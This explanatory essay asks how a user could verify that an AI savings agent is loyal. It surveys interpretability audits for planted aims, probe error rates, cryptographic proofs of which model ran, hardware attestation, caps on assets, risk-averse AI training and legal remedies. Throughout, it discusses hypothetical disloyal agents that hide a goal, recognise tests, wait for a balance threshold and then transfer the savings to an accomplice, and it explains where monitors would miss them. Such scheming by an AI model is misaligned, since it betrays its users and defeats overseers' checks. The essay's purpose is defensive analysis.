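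The success of the earlier audits is weaker evidence for inspecting the inside of a model than it appears, because it depended heavily on the training data, according to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. They cite later experiments in which AI auditors succeeded when their sparse autoencoder had learned from the same data as the model, but failed when its data left out the invented documents.

They repeated the audit with text readings, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor and a natural language autoencoder that had never been trained on the Oxford documents. The auditor could find the aim without access to the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably improve its results. Text readings raised its success rate when it could search all the training data. When it could search only the part that contained the invented documents, it found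 them almost immediately, and the readings added nothing.

In a typical successful run, the auditor got the model to do something odd, such as put chocolate in a recipe. It then took readings of the response and found phrases like "known reward model biases". A waiting savings agent does nothing odd before month 80, so an auditor would have no odd response to start from. However, the researchers also took readings while the model answered general questions such as "What is your hidden goal?", and the Oxford study sometimes appeared in those readings too.

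There are two reasons for caution. First, autoencoders trained on a later layer revealed individual biases but not the overall aim, and an auditor examining an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose. Second, the model had read documents that named and described the aim, so the verbaliser could repeat that description. An aim that arose by accident in training might never have been described in any text.

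#### Planted loyalties and secret words

Few white-box tests have dealt with planted loyalties. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a set of 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, including secret geopolitical loyalty. White-box tools sometimes helped the study's AI investigator, but it did best with black-box tools.

A later method did better on the same set of models. It adds a small number of weights to a model and trains them so that the model describes what it has learned to do. bigsnarfdude (2026) reports in *LLM Brain Probes vs LLM Behavioural Language* that the method produced at least one correct description for 89% of the models. An auditor would still have to tell the correct description from any wrong ones, and the figure covers all kinds of planted behaviour, not just loyalty.

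In a simpler comparison, researchers train a model to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied text readings to twelve such models, using autoencoders built for the original versions. The readings contained the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions. At the lower rate, an auditor who took 20 readings would have about a 95% chance of seeing the word at least once, if the readings were independent.

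The auditor would still have to recognise the secret word among all the other words. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues made that easier in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) by describing how the trained model's activations differed from the original's. This recovered the secret word for most of their models.

A secret loyalty might be visible in the same way if it is as active as the secret word. The model's task is to hint at "moon", so it has to keep that word active all the time. The same may be true of an agent that slants its advice every day in favour of one fund company, but an agent waiting for a trigger may not need its beneficiary's name until the trigger appears. Comparing two versions of a model also requires an original without the loyalty, which probably only the developer has.

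### What an alarm and a pass are worth

Suppose 1% of agents are disloyal, and a probe flags 99% of disloyal agents and 1% of loyal ones. Among 10,000 agents, it would flag 99 of the 100 disloyal agents and 99 of the 9,900 loyal ones. A flagged agent would therefore have only a 50% chance of being disloyal.

A pass is much more informative. The probe passes 9,801 loyal agents and one disloyal one, so an agent that passes has about a 0.01% chance of being disloyal. If *p* is the share of agents that are disloyal, *t* the share of those that the probe catches, and *f* the false alarm rate, then

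$$P(\text{disloyal} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{p(1-t)}{p(1-t) + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

This 0.01% would reassure almost any saver, but it depends on the 99% catch rate, which has to be measured on agents known to be disloyal. In practice, those are agents that researchers made disloyal on purpose. If a probe flagged all of 300 such agents, its makers could be 95% confident that it catches more than 99% of agents made in the same way. They still wouldn't know whether it catches agents whose disloyalty arose differently and produces different internal activity.

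The table shows what happens if the probe flags this other kind of disloyal agent only 1% of the time, no more often than it flags a loyal one.

| The 100 disloyal agents | Number caught | Chance of disloyalty after an alarm | Chance of disloyalty after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of the kind used to validate the probe | 99 | 50% | 0.01% |
| Half of that kind, half of the other | 50 | 34% | 0.5% |
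| All of the other kind | 1 | 1% | 1% |

If half the disloyal agents are of the other kind, a pass leaves about 50 times as much risk as the saver thought. If all of them are, the probe is useless, because the likelihood ratio is 1, as it was for a waiting agent's clean months. The probe's test results would be the same whether none, half or all of the disloyal agents were of the other kind, because the tests included only the first kind.

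The calculation also treats agents as separate individuals, although thousands of them may share the same weights. If the disloyalty is in the weights, either all the copies have it or none do. The 1% is then the chance that the shared model is disloyal, and testing a thousand copies is closer to testing one agent than to testing a thousand separate ones.

Running a probe on every decision would also produce many false alarms. At 20 decisions a day and a 1% false alarm rate, a loyal savings agent would set off the probe about once every five days. A developer with a million such agents would get 200,000 false alarms a day. The developer could reduce these by raising the score needed for an alarm, which would let more real betrayals through, or by sending each alarm to a slower, more accurate check.

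Text readings could serve as that second check. The verbaliser generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run it on every token of a conversation longer than about ten thousand tokens. Reading a few dozen activations around a suspicious transfer would be practical.

### Whether the readings are true

A saver who gets a reading such as "paying the user's builder" needs to know whether it is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that readings make false claims about the text in front of the model at a substantial rate, and that more training did not reduce that rate. Claims about the general theme are more reliable than specific details, and a claim that recurs at several nearby tokens is more likely to be true. The researchers had no similar check for claims about what the model was thinking or planning, which are the claims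 a saver cares about, so the error rate for those is unknown.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the training method tests whether a text identifies an activation, when it should test whether the text describes it correctly. A text can contain enough information for the reconstructor to rebuild the activation and still misdescribe it, much as a library's shelf number identifies a book without describing its plot.

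*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses an independently developed version of the method. That version's descriptions could be used to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple probes were better at classifying the same activations.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also argues that training cannot penalise the false version of a claim if reversing the claim leaves the rebuilt activation unchanged. Suppose "paying the user's builder" and "paying an accomplice" lead to nearly the same reconstruction, because most of the activation concerns a bank transfer to a new recipient. Training would then do little to make the verbaliser identify the recipient correctly, which is the one detail the saver needs.

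Even a true reading may leave out how the agent used what it represented. In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, jaisood studied answers that something in the prompt may have influenced. The readings could include the influence but did not show whether it had changed the answer. The reconstructor did no better with an added sentence stating that it had than with one stating the opposite. A reading from a savings agent might include the commission that a fund pays the operator, but a loyal agent planning to warn the user could produce the same reading as a disloyal one trying to earn the commission.

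The readings might also come mostly from the text the model was given. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) raised this possibility about earlier methods of the same kind. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a language model given the full text would probably score well on all five tests they used to track the quality of their readings. The Oxford audit is better evidence of hidden knowledge because the conversations with the model didn't contain the name of the fictional study.

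In *The Implications of Linguistic Illegibility for LLM Security* (2026), Mickens extends the criticism beyond text readings, arguing that both a model's own words and the linguistic features researchers extract from its activations can be unreliable guides to its internal computation. If so, the names given to a sparse autoencoder's features may also be wrong, and two tools that describe a network in words could be wrong in the same way.

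Some of these faults look fixable. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested whether readings can reveal that a hint misled a model, or that a model silently made something up. Letting the verbaliser use several layers and positions improved the results, and the paper also found ways to reduce false claims. All of its audits improved at first, but some became less successful after very long training. A developer therefore can't assume that longer training makes an autoencoder better at exposing disloyalty.

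#### Planted cases and empty searches

Most of the successes described here involved deliberately altered models, usually ones given a short, narrow round of extra training. Such training can leave traces in a model's activations even when the model is processing unrelated text, which makes the planted behaviour easier to find. A disposition that developed gradually throughout training may leave no such traces. Researchers can make their test models more realistic by mixing the planted examples into a large amount of ordinary training data, but they have no confirmed case of a naturally disloyal agent to compare these models with.

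If a search finds no disloyal aim, the agent may be loyal. But the tool may also have looked at the wrong layer or token, or the aim may not be active yet or may be in a form the tool cannot express. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider a model with a planted trigger that it can't put into words but that other methods can detect. ZURB's *You Can See Inside the Model Now. You Still Can't Trust It* reports a comment by Tom McGrath of Goodfire, an interpretability company, that something can be present without showing up in the Jacobian lens, and that an auditor wants a stronger guarantee.

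A positive finding is more useful than a negative one, provided that someone can confirm it. If a reading reveals an accomplice's name, investigators can search the payment records for it. But even after a hundred readings with no name, they still don't know whether the tool would have revealed one if it existed.

### Nanda's argument and the replies

The hopeful case for interpretability is that a clever deceptive AI can say whatever its overseers want to hear, but faking its own internal processing seems much harder, so overseers should look inside. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda calls this an isolated demand for rigour. Its proponents are right about the weaknesses of testing behaviour, but they don't examine interpretability tools as strictly.

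He still thinks the tools could help. In a July 2025 interview, Wiblin summarised his view as the hope that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would be useful if other techniques fill the gaps. Taken literally, that means an 81% chance of picking up any given concept when the model uses it. If a plan to steal the savings involved three suspicious concepts, and the tools' chances of catching each were independent, they would miss all three less than 1% of the time. But a plan made up of innocent concepts would raise no suspicion even if the tools picked up every one.

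Combining methods helps most when they fail for different reasons. In an earlier example, a disloyal agent had a 12% chance of passing 20 staged temptations. Suppose a scan of its activations would also miss it 10% of the time, for unrelated reasons, and that loyal agents always pass both checks. A disloyal agent would then pass both 1.2% of the time, and a 5% suspicion of disloyalty would fall to about 0.06% after two passes. The improvement is smaller if the agents that recognise tests are also the ones that keep their plans out of their activations.

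Others expect more from these methods. Amodei wrote in 2025 that several recent breakthroughs had convinced him the field was on the right track and had a real chance of success, though he worried that AI was advancing faster. One reader of Nanda's essay replied that a tool could be a useful alarm without explaining the whole model. The reader argued that writing a cake recipe doesn't call for advanced bioengineering, so internal activity related to bioengineering during that task would deserve attention, whatever else was going on inside the model. For the savings agent, the equivalent would be activity related to avoiding detection during a routine tax payment.

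These positions are closer than they sound. Nanda accepts that tools can catch some disloyal agents, and the reader's proposal doesn't require tools that catch every one. Both differ from Amodei mainly over how reliable the tools could become before AI systems are powerful enough for failures to be catastrophic. None of them has shown that a clean scan of one of today's models would justify giving it control of a large account.

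### Where practice stands

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which Nanda leads, announced that it was turning away from trying to understand networks completely. As *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains, the team picks problems that directly affect whether advanced AI goes well, and measures progress on *proxy tasks*, which are testable stand-ins for those problems. For example, it could measure whether a tool helps auditors find a planted aim, instead of how completely the tool explains the network. In a talk about the change, Nanda cited Anthropic's work on test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as one of the projects that had influenced him.

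One critic of the change, commenting on the announcement, argued that nobody can predict how the most important breakthroughs will turn out to be useful, and that Newton and Darwin could not have planned theirs this way. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, yogesh objects that a verbaliser can invent the thoughts that overseers want to monitor, and argues that researchers should commit either to understanding the machine or to improving a measured result. The concern about invented thoughts is weaker when the measured result is an audit with a known answer, because a tool that invents thoughts will tend to name the wrong aim, but stronger when a developer applies the same tool to a model whose aims nobody knows.

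Anthropic increasingly applies its interpretability methods to real models, partly to make unsafe behaviour easier to detect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues plan to check for unspoken test awareness in future pre-release audits. They use text readings mainly to generate hypotheses, then try to confirm them by other methods, and they advise scepticism about any single factual claim in a reading. A reading that suggested the 5,000 payment was going to an accomplice would be a good reason to hold the money and ask the user, but the absence of such a reading would be weak grounds for letting the agent make larger payments unsupervised.

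## Linking the inspected model to the agent that serves the user

An inspector who finds a model loyal has examined one set of weights at one time. The user deals with an agent that runs on somebody else's computers, with its own prompt, memory and tools. The inspection protects the user's savings account only if the inspector is honest and competent, the agent runs on the inspected weights, and nothing in its prompt, memory, tools or later updates changes whom it serves.

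Companies have ordinary commercial reasons to break these links. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, lists ways a provider could save money, such as sending requests to a smaller model when demand is high, storing the weights less precisely, or returning a cached answer. If a provider does this only occasionally, customers can't tell from the text. According to *VeriLLM* (2025), providers may also alter prompts for commercial reasons. Even if nobody intends to betray the user, the inspector's finding would then apply to a different system from the one that manages the money.

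The blogger Kind distinguishes four guarantees a customer would want: the provider passes on the input unaltered, keeps the requested settings, runs the requested model, and returns the output that model generated. Cryptographers have recently made a lot of progress on the third guarantee.

### How a provider can prove which weights it ran

In November 2026, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team released FlashProve, a prototype it built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes the basic idea, which is that a provider commits to a model and then proves that each response came from it.

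The provider first computes a *commitment*, a short fingerprint *C*, from the weights *W* and some random numbers *r*, and publishes it. In practice nobody can find different weights that fit the same fingerprint, so the provider can't later pass off other weights as the ones it committed to. The random numbers prevent anyone from learning the weights from the fingerprint.

When the model has answered a request, the provider produces a proof of a statement that is, in simplified form,

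$$\text{there exist } W \text{ and } r \text{ such that } \mathrm{Com}(W, r) = C \text{ and } F(W, x) = y$$

Here *x* is the input, *y* is the output, Com is the procedure for computing commitments, and *F* is the exact arithmetic of the network. The user's computer then checks the proof using *C*, *x* and *y*, without ever receiving *W* or *r*. The proof is *zero-knowledge*, which means the user learns that the statement is true and nothing else about the weights.

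A home computer can check a calculation that needed a data-centre chip without repeating it. The prover encodes the calculation's intermediate numbers as polynomials, and the rules of the network become equations between those polynomials. If the prover cheats anywhere, the two sides of some equation are different polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree one million, for example, agree at no more than a million points. FlashProve picks points from a set of about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ numbers, so a check at one random point would miss such an error at most about once in 18 trillion attempts. The prover has to commit to its polynomials before it learns which points the check will use, and it masks the values it reveals with random numbers to protect the weights.

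### The test on Llama 4 Maverick

Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion weights, of which it uses about 17 billion for each token. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, and Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, report these results from one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip:

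| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Longest request | 1,024 tokens |
| Proving speed | About 110 tokens a second in batches of 24 requests; 17 for a single request |
| GPU time compared with ordinary inference | About 72 times; 94 times at the heaviest load tested |
| Size of each proof | 18.78 MB |
| Time to check a proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 on one |
| Time to compute the commitment | 39 minutes, for about 16 million requests |

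This is much faster than the only earlier proof for the same model, which took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) cites another system that needed close to 15 minutes to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights.

The figure of 110 tokens a second counts the tokens that go through the network, but a proof confirms far fewer. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a paper on a competing system, explains that by default each FlashProve proof checks one token, the model's top choice after the text in the window. At the reported batch speed, that is one confirmed token about every nine seconds. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but against a looser standard than the model's top choice.

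A looser standard would probably still catch a changed digit in an account number, since a model copying that number would give a wrong digit a very low probability. It might not help much when the model is almost equally likely to recommend either of two funds. FlashProve doesn't check how the provider draws a reply from the model's probabilities, so a provider could generate several replies with the committed weights and keep the one it prefers. If the model recommends the provider's own fund 30% of the time, five attempts give the provider an 83% chance of getting that recommendation at least once.

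Solberg's system, Sable, closes this gap by fixing the random choices with a number that depends on the client. It also proves the whole reply, including where it stops, whereas FlashProve's check accepts a truncated reply as a shorter one. Sable has handled 16,384 tokens with a 32-billion-weight model, and its proof for a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents at public GPU prices. Proofs for twenty such requests a day would cost about $467 a year, which someone with six-figure savings might well pay.

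But Sable's proofs are much larger, about 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens, and they are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that a provider with secret weights would reveal them after about 20,000 proofs, the number needed in one day for a thousand savings agents making 20 requests each, so for now Sable suits open models.

#### Proving a slightly different model

FlashProve and Sable both replace the network's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, because ordinary rounding varies with the hardware and with how the provider groups requests. Solberg reports that FlashProve's version of Maverick chooses a different top token from the 16-bit original at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B differs from its original at 13.7% of positions. The loss of ability can still be small. On two newer Qwen models, Sable's version stayed within 1.7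 percentage points of the original on a general knowledge test and a mathematics test.

The proof covers a whole-number version of the model, so an inspector who examined the original has not examined quite the same model. The simplest remedy is to inspect the whole-number version and serve it to users. Song objects that if a provider serves the original but generates proofs for the whole-number version, it will sometimes have no valid proof for an honest reply.

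Song's own design checks a random sample of the computation and allows for rounding, so it works with the model as the provider normally runs it. This suits a customer who fears that the provider will substitute a cheaper model. With the default settings, however, a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every reply and still pass. Lowering the limit to a tenth requires 6.6 times as much proving work, and a thief could still change an account number without failing the check, because its eight digits are at most about 3% of a 300-token reply. Song explicitly excludes small tampering of this kind from the guarantee.

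#### Trusting the checker

Cryptographic proof also depends on software. FlashProve comes with a fast checking program and a slower one written in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. The two programs agreed on every test proof, but Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't promise that its paper, Lean protocol and running code match. People have to compare them by hand. Claude helped build the system, and Constantin writes that the team wrote the main guarantees in Lean partly because Claude's choices can be hard to audit. A user worried about disloyal AI therefore has a particular reason to want the paper, protocol and code compared.

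### A proof of origin

Suppose the committed weights belong to an agent that has been waiting for the balance to pass 220,000. In month 80, it orders the transfer of the whole account to an accomplice. The provider proves that the committed model issued the order, and the user's computer accepts the proof. The cryptography has worked correctly, because the proof only had to show where the output came from.

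FlashProve can't distinguish an honest report from a lie, or a trade that serves the user from one that builds trust for a later theft. It helps verify loyalty only if someone has inspected the model. A commitment then makes the inspector's finding apply to every output that carries a valid proof, rather than only to a file that the provider may have stopped using the next day. The report of the *AViD Workshop 2026* describes this as a main use, because an auditor or user could learn whether the running model is the one that third parties evaluated.

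The commitment and the proof also help the user after a loss, because a provider that had published them could not claim that an intruder had substituted another model.

### Hardware attestation

Attestation takes fewer resources to establish what a remote computer is running. The provider runs the model in a protected part of the machine called a trusted execution environment. The hardware takes a fingerprint of the software there and signs a certificate with a key that traces back to the chip maker. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes how a client compares the certificate with the published fingerprints of the code before sending a prompt. Public logs can preserve the certificates so an auditor can later check what ran on a given day. The company Tinfoil (2026) extends this to the model's weights by publishing a commitment to them and binding it to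 the server.

Attestation avoids the 70- to 95-fold overhead of FlashProve because the model runs at its usual precision and nobody has to prove its arithmetic. Attestation can also cover more of the agent than FlashProve, which covers only the neural network. The certificate identifies the code, which can include the programs that assemble the prompt, save notes and send orders to the broker.

In return, the user has to trust the hardware. According to Song, this means trusting the chip maker's keys and firmware, and the chip's resistance to attacks that infer secrets from signals such as timing. Someone who extracts a signing key can issue certificates for software that isn't running. A FlashProve proof would still be valid evidence in that case, because its validity doesn't depend on which machine produced it.

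Recent experience gives some reason for caution. Miller describes a campaign in which a researcher planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who used them. The reseller OpenRouter then disconnected three providers, apparently including one that offers only attested inference. Three providers is a tiny sample, and the incident doesn't show that the protected hardware failed. A prompt can also leak before it reaches that hardware, though where it leaked may not matter much to the saver.

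An agent could combine attestation for the surrounding software with proofs for the few outputs that move money out of the account.

### The savings agent, link by link

The table assumes that the savings agent uses the best of these prototypes. A link is *proved* if the user can check it mathematically, *measured* if someone has evidence for it with some rate of error, and *trusted* if the user accepts it without a check.

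| Link | Status | What the user relies on |
|---|---|---|
| The inspected model has no disloyal aim | Measured | Tools whose error rates come mostly from planted cases |
| The inspector reported honestly | Trusted | The inspector |
| The commitment contains the inspected weights | Trusted; the inspector can check it | The inspector |
| The committed weights produced this output | Proved | Cryptography and the checking software |
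| The prompt and memory hold nothing harmful | Proved to be unchanged; otherwise measured or trusted | Whoever has read them |
| The agent received true information | Measured in part | Independent prices and records |
| The broker carried out this output and no other order | Measured | The broker's records |

The third link is easy to overlook. Anyone, including an inspector, can recompute a commitment like Sable's from an open model's public weights. FlashProve's commitment includes secret random numbers, so the provider would have to show these to the inspector or let the inspector watch it compute the commitment.

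#### Prompts and memory

Suppose the company that operates the agent adds "When several funds are suitable, choose our partner's" to the system prompt. A model with no disloyal aim may follow that instruction because it normally follows its operator. The user then gets slanted advice even though the weights pass the inspection and each proof is valid.

If the statement being proved includes the entire input, the user can read the operator's prompt. Operators often want to keep their prompts secret, and Song proposes including hidden prompts in the commitment. This would show the user that the operator had not changed the prompt since publishing the commitment. Someone still has to read the prompt and judge whether it is harmless, and that person should test it together with the weights.

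Memory is harder, because it is supposed to change. After five years the agent may have thousands of notes about the user's plans, past trades and preferred bank accounts. Song's design links each session to the state left by the previous one, so nobody could edit the notes between sessions without breaking the link. But Song acknowledges that the design doesn't ensure that tool outputs are true. If a web page falsely said that the user's bank had moved the account to a new number, and the agent saved that as a note, the proofs would still correctly show that the committed model wrote the note after reading the page.

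FlashProve's limit of 1,024 tokens, roughly 750 English words, would leave very little space for any of this. The limit will probably rise, since Sable already handles 16 times as much. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that the start-up Attestable supports a window about as large as Sable's, which it calls a temporary limit.

#### From output to order

A dishonest operator could show the user an output with a valid proof and send the broker a different order. The user would find out from the broker's records, perhaps after the money was gone. The broker could prevent this by refusing any order without a valid proof. At FlashProve's speed for a single request, proving takes about a minute and checking about 20 seconds. That delay is acceptable for a bank transfer but too long for some trades. Checking the proof gives no protection if the committed model itself ordered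 the theft.

#### Updates

When the provider changes the weights, the commitment has to change too, so the user's software can notice an update at once and refuse it. A product name, by contrast, can stay the same while the model behind it changes. The user must then choose between an inspected old model and an uninspected new one that may be more capable or fix known faults. Computing a new commitment takes 39 minutes, but inspecting the new model for loyalty will take far longer. If a provider releases updates faster than inspectors can work, its users will have to make that choice on trust.

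A commitment can also change even though the weights stay the same. Solberg notes that a FlashProve commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches, or about 16.5 million requests in batches of 24. A company with a million savings agents, each making 20 requests a day, would need a new commitment in less than a day. Each new commitment hides the weights differently, so users can't confirm that the model is the same by comparing fingerprints. They would need either a further proof that it is the same or an inspector's assurance.

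### Who inspects, and for whom

Anyone with enough computing power can inspect an open model. The saver and other users could together hire an inspector whom the developer has never met. With a closed model, only the developer and the people it gives access to can see the weights.

This is a problem when the developer could plausibly benefit from disloyalty. A developer could train the model to favor the developer's own products or its leaders' interests, and then certify it. Provable inference does not protect against this, because the developer would commit to the disloyal weights.

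A calculation shows how much independence is worth. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that an honest inspector's scan catches nine in ten disloyal models and never flags a loyal one. A pass then lowers a 5% suspicion to about 0.5%. Now let *c* be the chance that the inspector would pass the model whatever the scan found, given that the model is disloyal. The probability that a disloyal model passes becomes

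$$P(\text{pass} \mid \text{disloyal}) = c + (1-c)\times 0.1$$

If *c* is 10%, the suspicion after a pass is about 1%, and if *c* is 50%, it is about 2.8%. If the developer planted the loyalty and also runs the inspection, *c* is close to 1 and the suspicion stays at 5%. The result depends on how likely the inspector is to be dishonest when the model is disloyal, and a company's good general reputation may be a poor guide to that.

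A second inspector protects against dishonesty more than against weak tools. Suppose two inspectors each have an independent 10% chance of being dishonest and passing every model, but use the same scan and so miss the same models. If both pass a model, the probability that it is disloyal falls to about 0.57%, close to the 0.5% that honest inspectors could achieve with that scan. The inspectors would need tools that fail in different ways to reduce it much further. Someone could test the inspectors' competence by mixing models with planted loyalties among ordinary ones, without saying which are which. But a dishonest inspector could do well on this test and still lie about the user's model.

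Developers can give people they don't employ access to unreleased systems. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how government institutes in the United States and Britain, under agreements with the company, tested several versions of its defences against misuse before release. The institutes examined whether outsiders could misuse the models, which is a different question from whom the models serve.

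The British institute's investigation of Claude Mythos 5 better shows how independent such evaluators can be. Its researchers published findings unflattering to Anthropic, but they lacked details of the company's training. Those details would matter even more in a search for a planted loyalty, which may be easier to find in the training data than in the finished model. An evaluator would need the right to see training records, choose which version to examine, and publish unwelcome results without the developer's consent.

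Government evaluators are better suited to checking an agent for hidden loyalty to a company than to a government. Senior officials are among those likely to benefit from a planted loyalty, so an institute that reports to them isn't independent on that question. An inspector working for foreign users or a consumer group would have different weaknesses and might catch what the institute had reason to miss.

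Evaluators with lasting access could also replace some of the cryptography. If they hold the weights, the full input and the random seed, they can rerun a sample of the agent's past requests and compare the results. Song accepts that this check is effective for anyone who has all three. Rerunning a request takes about as much compute as ordinary inference. The user would then rely on the evaluators to choose the sample fairly and to keep private the account details they read.

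## Reducing what depends on loyalty

A user who can't find out what an agent intends can still limit what it would gain by being disloyal. Shops similarly limit what a new cashier could steal by keeping little cash in the till and withholding the key to the safe, and they can do this without first determining whether the cashier is honest.

In the earlier threshold model, betrayal is worthwhile for the agent once the assets within its reach, *S*, exceed (*V* + (1 − *q*)*L*)/*q*, which came to 220,000. There is a protective measure for each of the four variables.

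| Measure | What changes | Betrayal pays above |
|---|---|---|
| Cap what the agent can reach | *S* never exceeds 150,000 | 220,000, as before |
| Have the bank delay large transfers | *q* falls from 0.5 to 0.4 | 300,000 |
| End the agent's work on other accounts too if it is caught | *L* rises from 100,000 to 150,000 | 270,000 |
| Give the agent more of what it wants for good service | *V* rises from 60,000 to 80,000 | 260,000 |

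### Capping what the agent can reach

The savings account passes 150,000 in month 41. Suppose the broker then moves each month's gain, about 1,500, to an account the agent cannot access. Trying to steal the remaining 150,000, with an even chance of success, is worth 25,000 to the agent, while continued service is worth 60,000. Even an agent that intended from the first day to steal therefore has no reason to try, and the user does not need to detect that intention.

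The cap works only while the agent's chance of success stays below 64%. It also applies to one account at a time. If thousands of copies acted on the same day for a shared aim, the only loss to that aim from failure might be a single retraining. Divided among all those accounts, that loss would make *L* close to zero, and the threshold would fall to 120,000 per account, below the cap. The cap also does little about skimming, because an agent diverting 0.1 percentage points a month would still take 150 a month from a balance of 150,000.

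Someone other than the agent has to enforce the limit. In *Designing Loyalty*, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) point out that agents now use their users' shared credentials, so a bank cannot tell the agent from the user and cannot refuse a request that exceeds what the user allowed. They want standards bodies to develop short-lived credentials that cover a single task and can be revoked by the user at once. A bank could then check the agent's limit itself.

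### Agents that prefer a sure payment

The threshold formula assumes that twice as much money is worth twice as much to the agent. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, proposes training AIs to which it is worth less than twice as much. Developers would also pay these AIs for their work and let them spend the money, after some vetting, on whatever they value, so that even an AI with bad aims would have something to lose.

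The proposed way of valuing wealth *w*, in dollars, is

$$u(w) = 1 - e^{-\alpha w}$$

where α sets how averse to risk the AI is. With α at 0.01, the first $100 adds 0.63 to the AI's utility, the next $100 adds 0.23, and everything beyond $1,000 adds less than 0.0001. Suppose such an AI sees a 50% chance that a rebellion would win it the whole universe, and a 51% chance that humans would keep a promise to pay it *x* dollars for cooperating. Failure or a broken promise leaves it with nothing. It cooperates if

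$$0.51\,(1 - e^{-0.01x}) > 0.5$$

which holds once *x* reaches about $394. If the AI discounts the future by 10% a year, that is a wage of roughly ten cents a day. A risk-neutral AI would want nearly the whole universe.

For the savings account, with the balance measured in dollars, this agent values a 50% chance of stealing $221,672 about as much as a sure $69. It gains almost nothing by waiting for a larger balance, though it may still wait for a better chance of success.

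Forethought warns that too much risk aversion creates a different problem. A more cautious AI might prefer a 99% chance of stealing $10 to a 51% chance of earning $394. Under the same formula with α at 0.01, the AI would turn down that theft but accept a 99% chance of stealing $100. An agent that stole unnoticed would also collect its wage. Risk aversion might therefore replace one ruinous theft with many small ones, which a saver could survive and might catch with independent records.

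A much lower α would avoid this and could still prevent takeovers. At a ten-thousandth of the earlier value, the necessary offer rises to about $3.94 million, or $1,000 a day, which might be affordable for a very capable system. But it would hardly help the saver, because an agent with this α would value a 50% chance of getting 221,672 at about 105,000, while a risk-neutral agent would value it at about 111,000. So the right degree of risk aversion depends on which theft it is meant to prevent.

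Thornley and MacAskill argue that such an agent need not invest too timidly, because it is cautious about its own pay. Hedge funds already design bonuses so that traders who are careful with their own money take more risk with the fund's.

Their main condition is that the AI must think it is more likely to be paid than to rebel successfully, and an extremely powerful AI might not think so. Developers also control most of what an AI sees, so it may doubt their promises. And an AI that already cares about large gains could fake risk aversion throughout training. A reader of Forethought's newsletter worried that the scheme would also remove the warning that failed rebellions give, because AIs would rebel only when they were sure to win. The reply was that an AI which revealed its bad aims in exchange for payment would give the same kind of warning without the damage.

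Thornley and MacAskill also concede that caution learned on small gambles may not extend to a real chance of taking over the world, which nobody can safely stage as a test. This matters less for the saver, because they suggest training on prizes below $1,000 and testing with prizes up to $100,000, which is not far from the size of the account.

Early results are mixed. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote a description of a risk-averse character, gave it to a copy of each of four open models, and trained the originals to respond as the copies did. On menus of hypothetical gambles, the two Gemma models came to choose much as their copies did, while the two Qwen models improved far less. When the researchers changed the format, for example by making the model act through a tool, the best Qwen versions chose as intended in 90% and 95% of cases.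 The larger Gemma model was too cautious whenever the choice was close. All four models also became more inclined to choose early rewards, which might make an agent less willing to wait for a chance to betray its user but also worse at planning for that user's retirement.

Without such training, models seem to be moving the other way. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) gave OpenAI models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 game tokens and a fixed number for certain. GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at about 7.6 tokens and GPT-5.6 at about 9.5, which the paper treats as risk-neutral. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious, and Opus 5.5 often refused to choose. The researchers warn that answers about lotteries may not predict what an agent does when it has real work and opportunities.

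### What the law can reach

A court can find a breach of loyalty without establishing what the agent wanted. A lawyer who trades shares using a client's confidential information has breached the duty even if the client loses nothing. Cheong, Hua and colleagues set out the remedies in US law in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*. The agent must give up any profit from the breach and compensate the principal for any harm. For a human agent, this raises *L*, because income, reputation and sometimes freedom are at stake.

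An AI agent has none of these to lose. Cheong and colleagues also find no single party who fits the law's idea of an agent. Suppose the savings agent keeps buying an overpriced fund. The cause might lie with the company that trained the model, the one that runs it, the one that wrote its instructions, or a web page the agent read. The user has no contract with most of these parties, and an outsider can't tell careless testing from a deliberate decision to accept the risk.

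The rule that employers are liable for their employees' actions is also hard to apply to AI agents. Courts ask whether the employee was doing the job or pursuing some personal purpose, and that question has no settled meaning for software. Cheong and colleagues suggest strict liability for defined harms, so that the user need not prove fault. They also suggest putting the burden of proof on companies that control the evidence.

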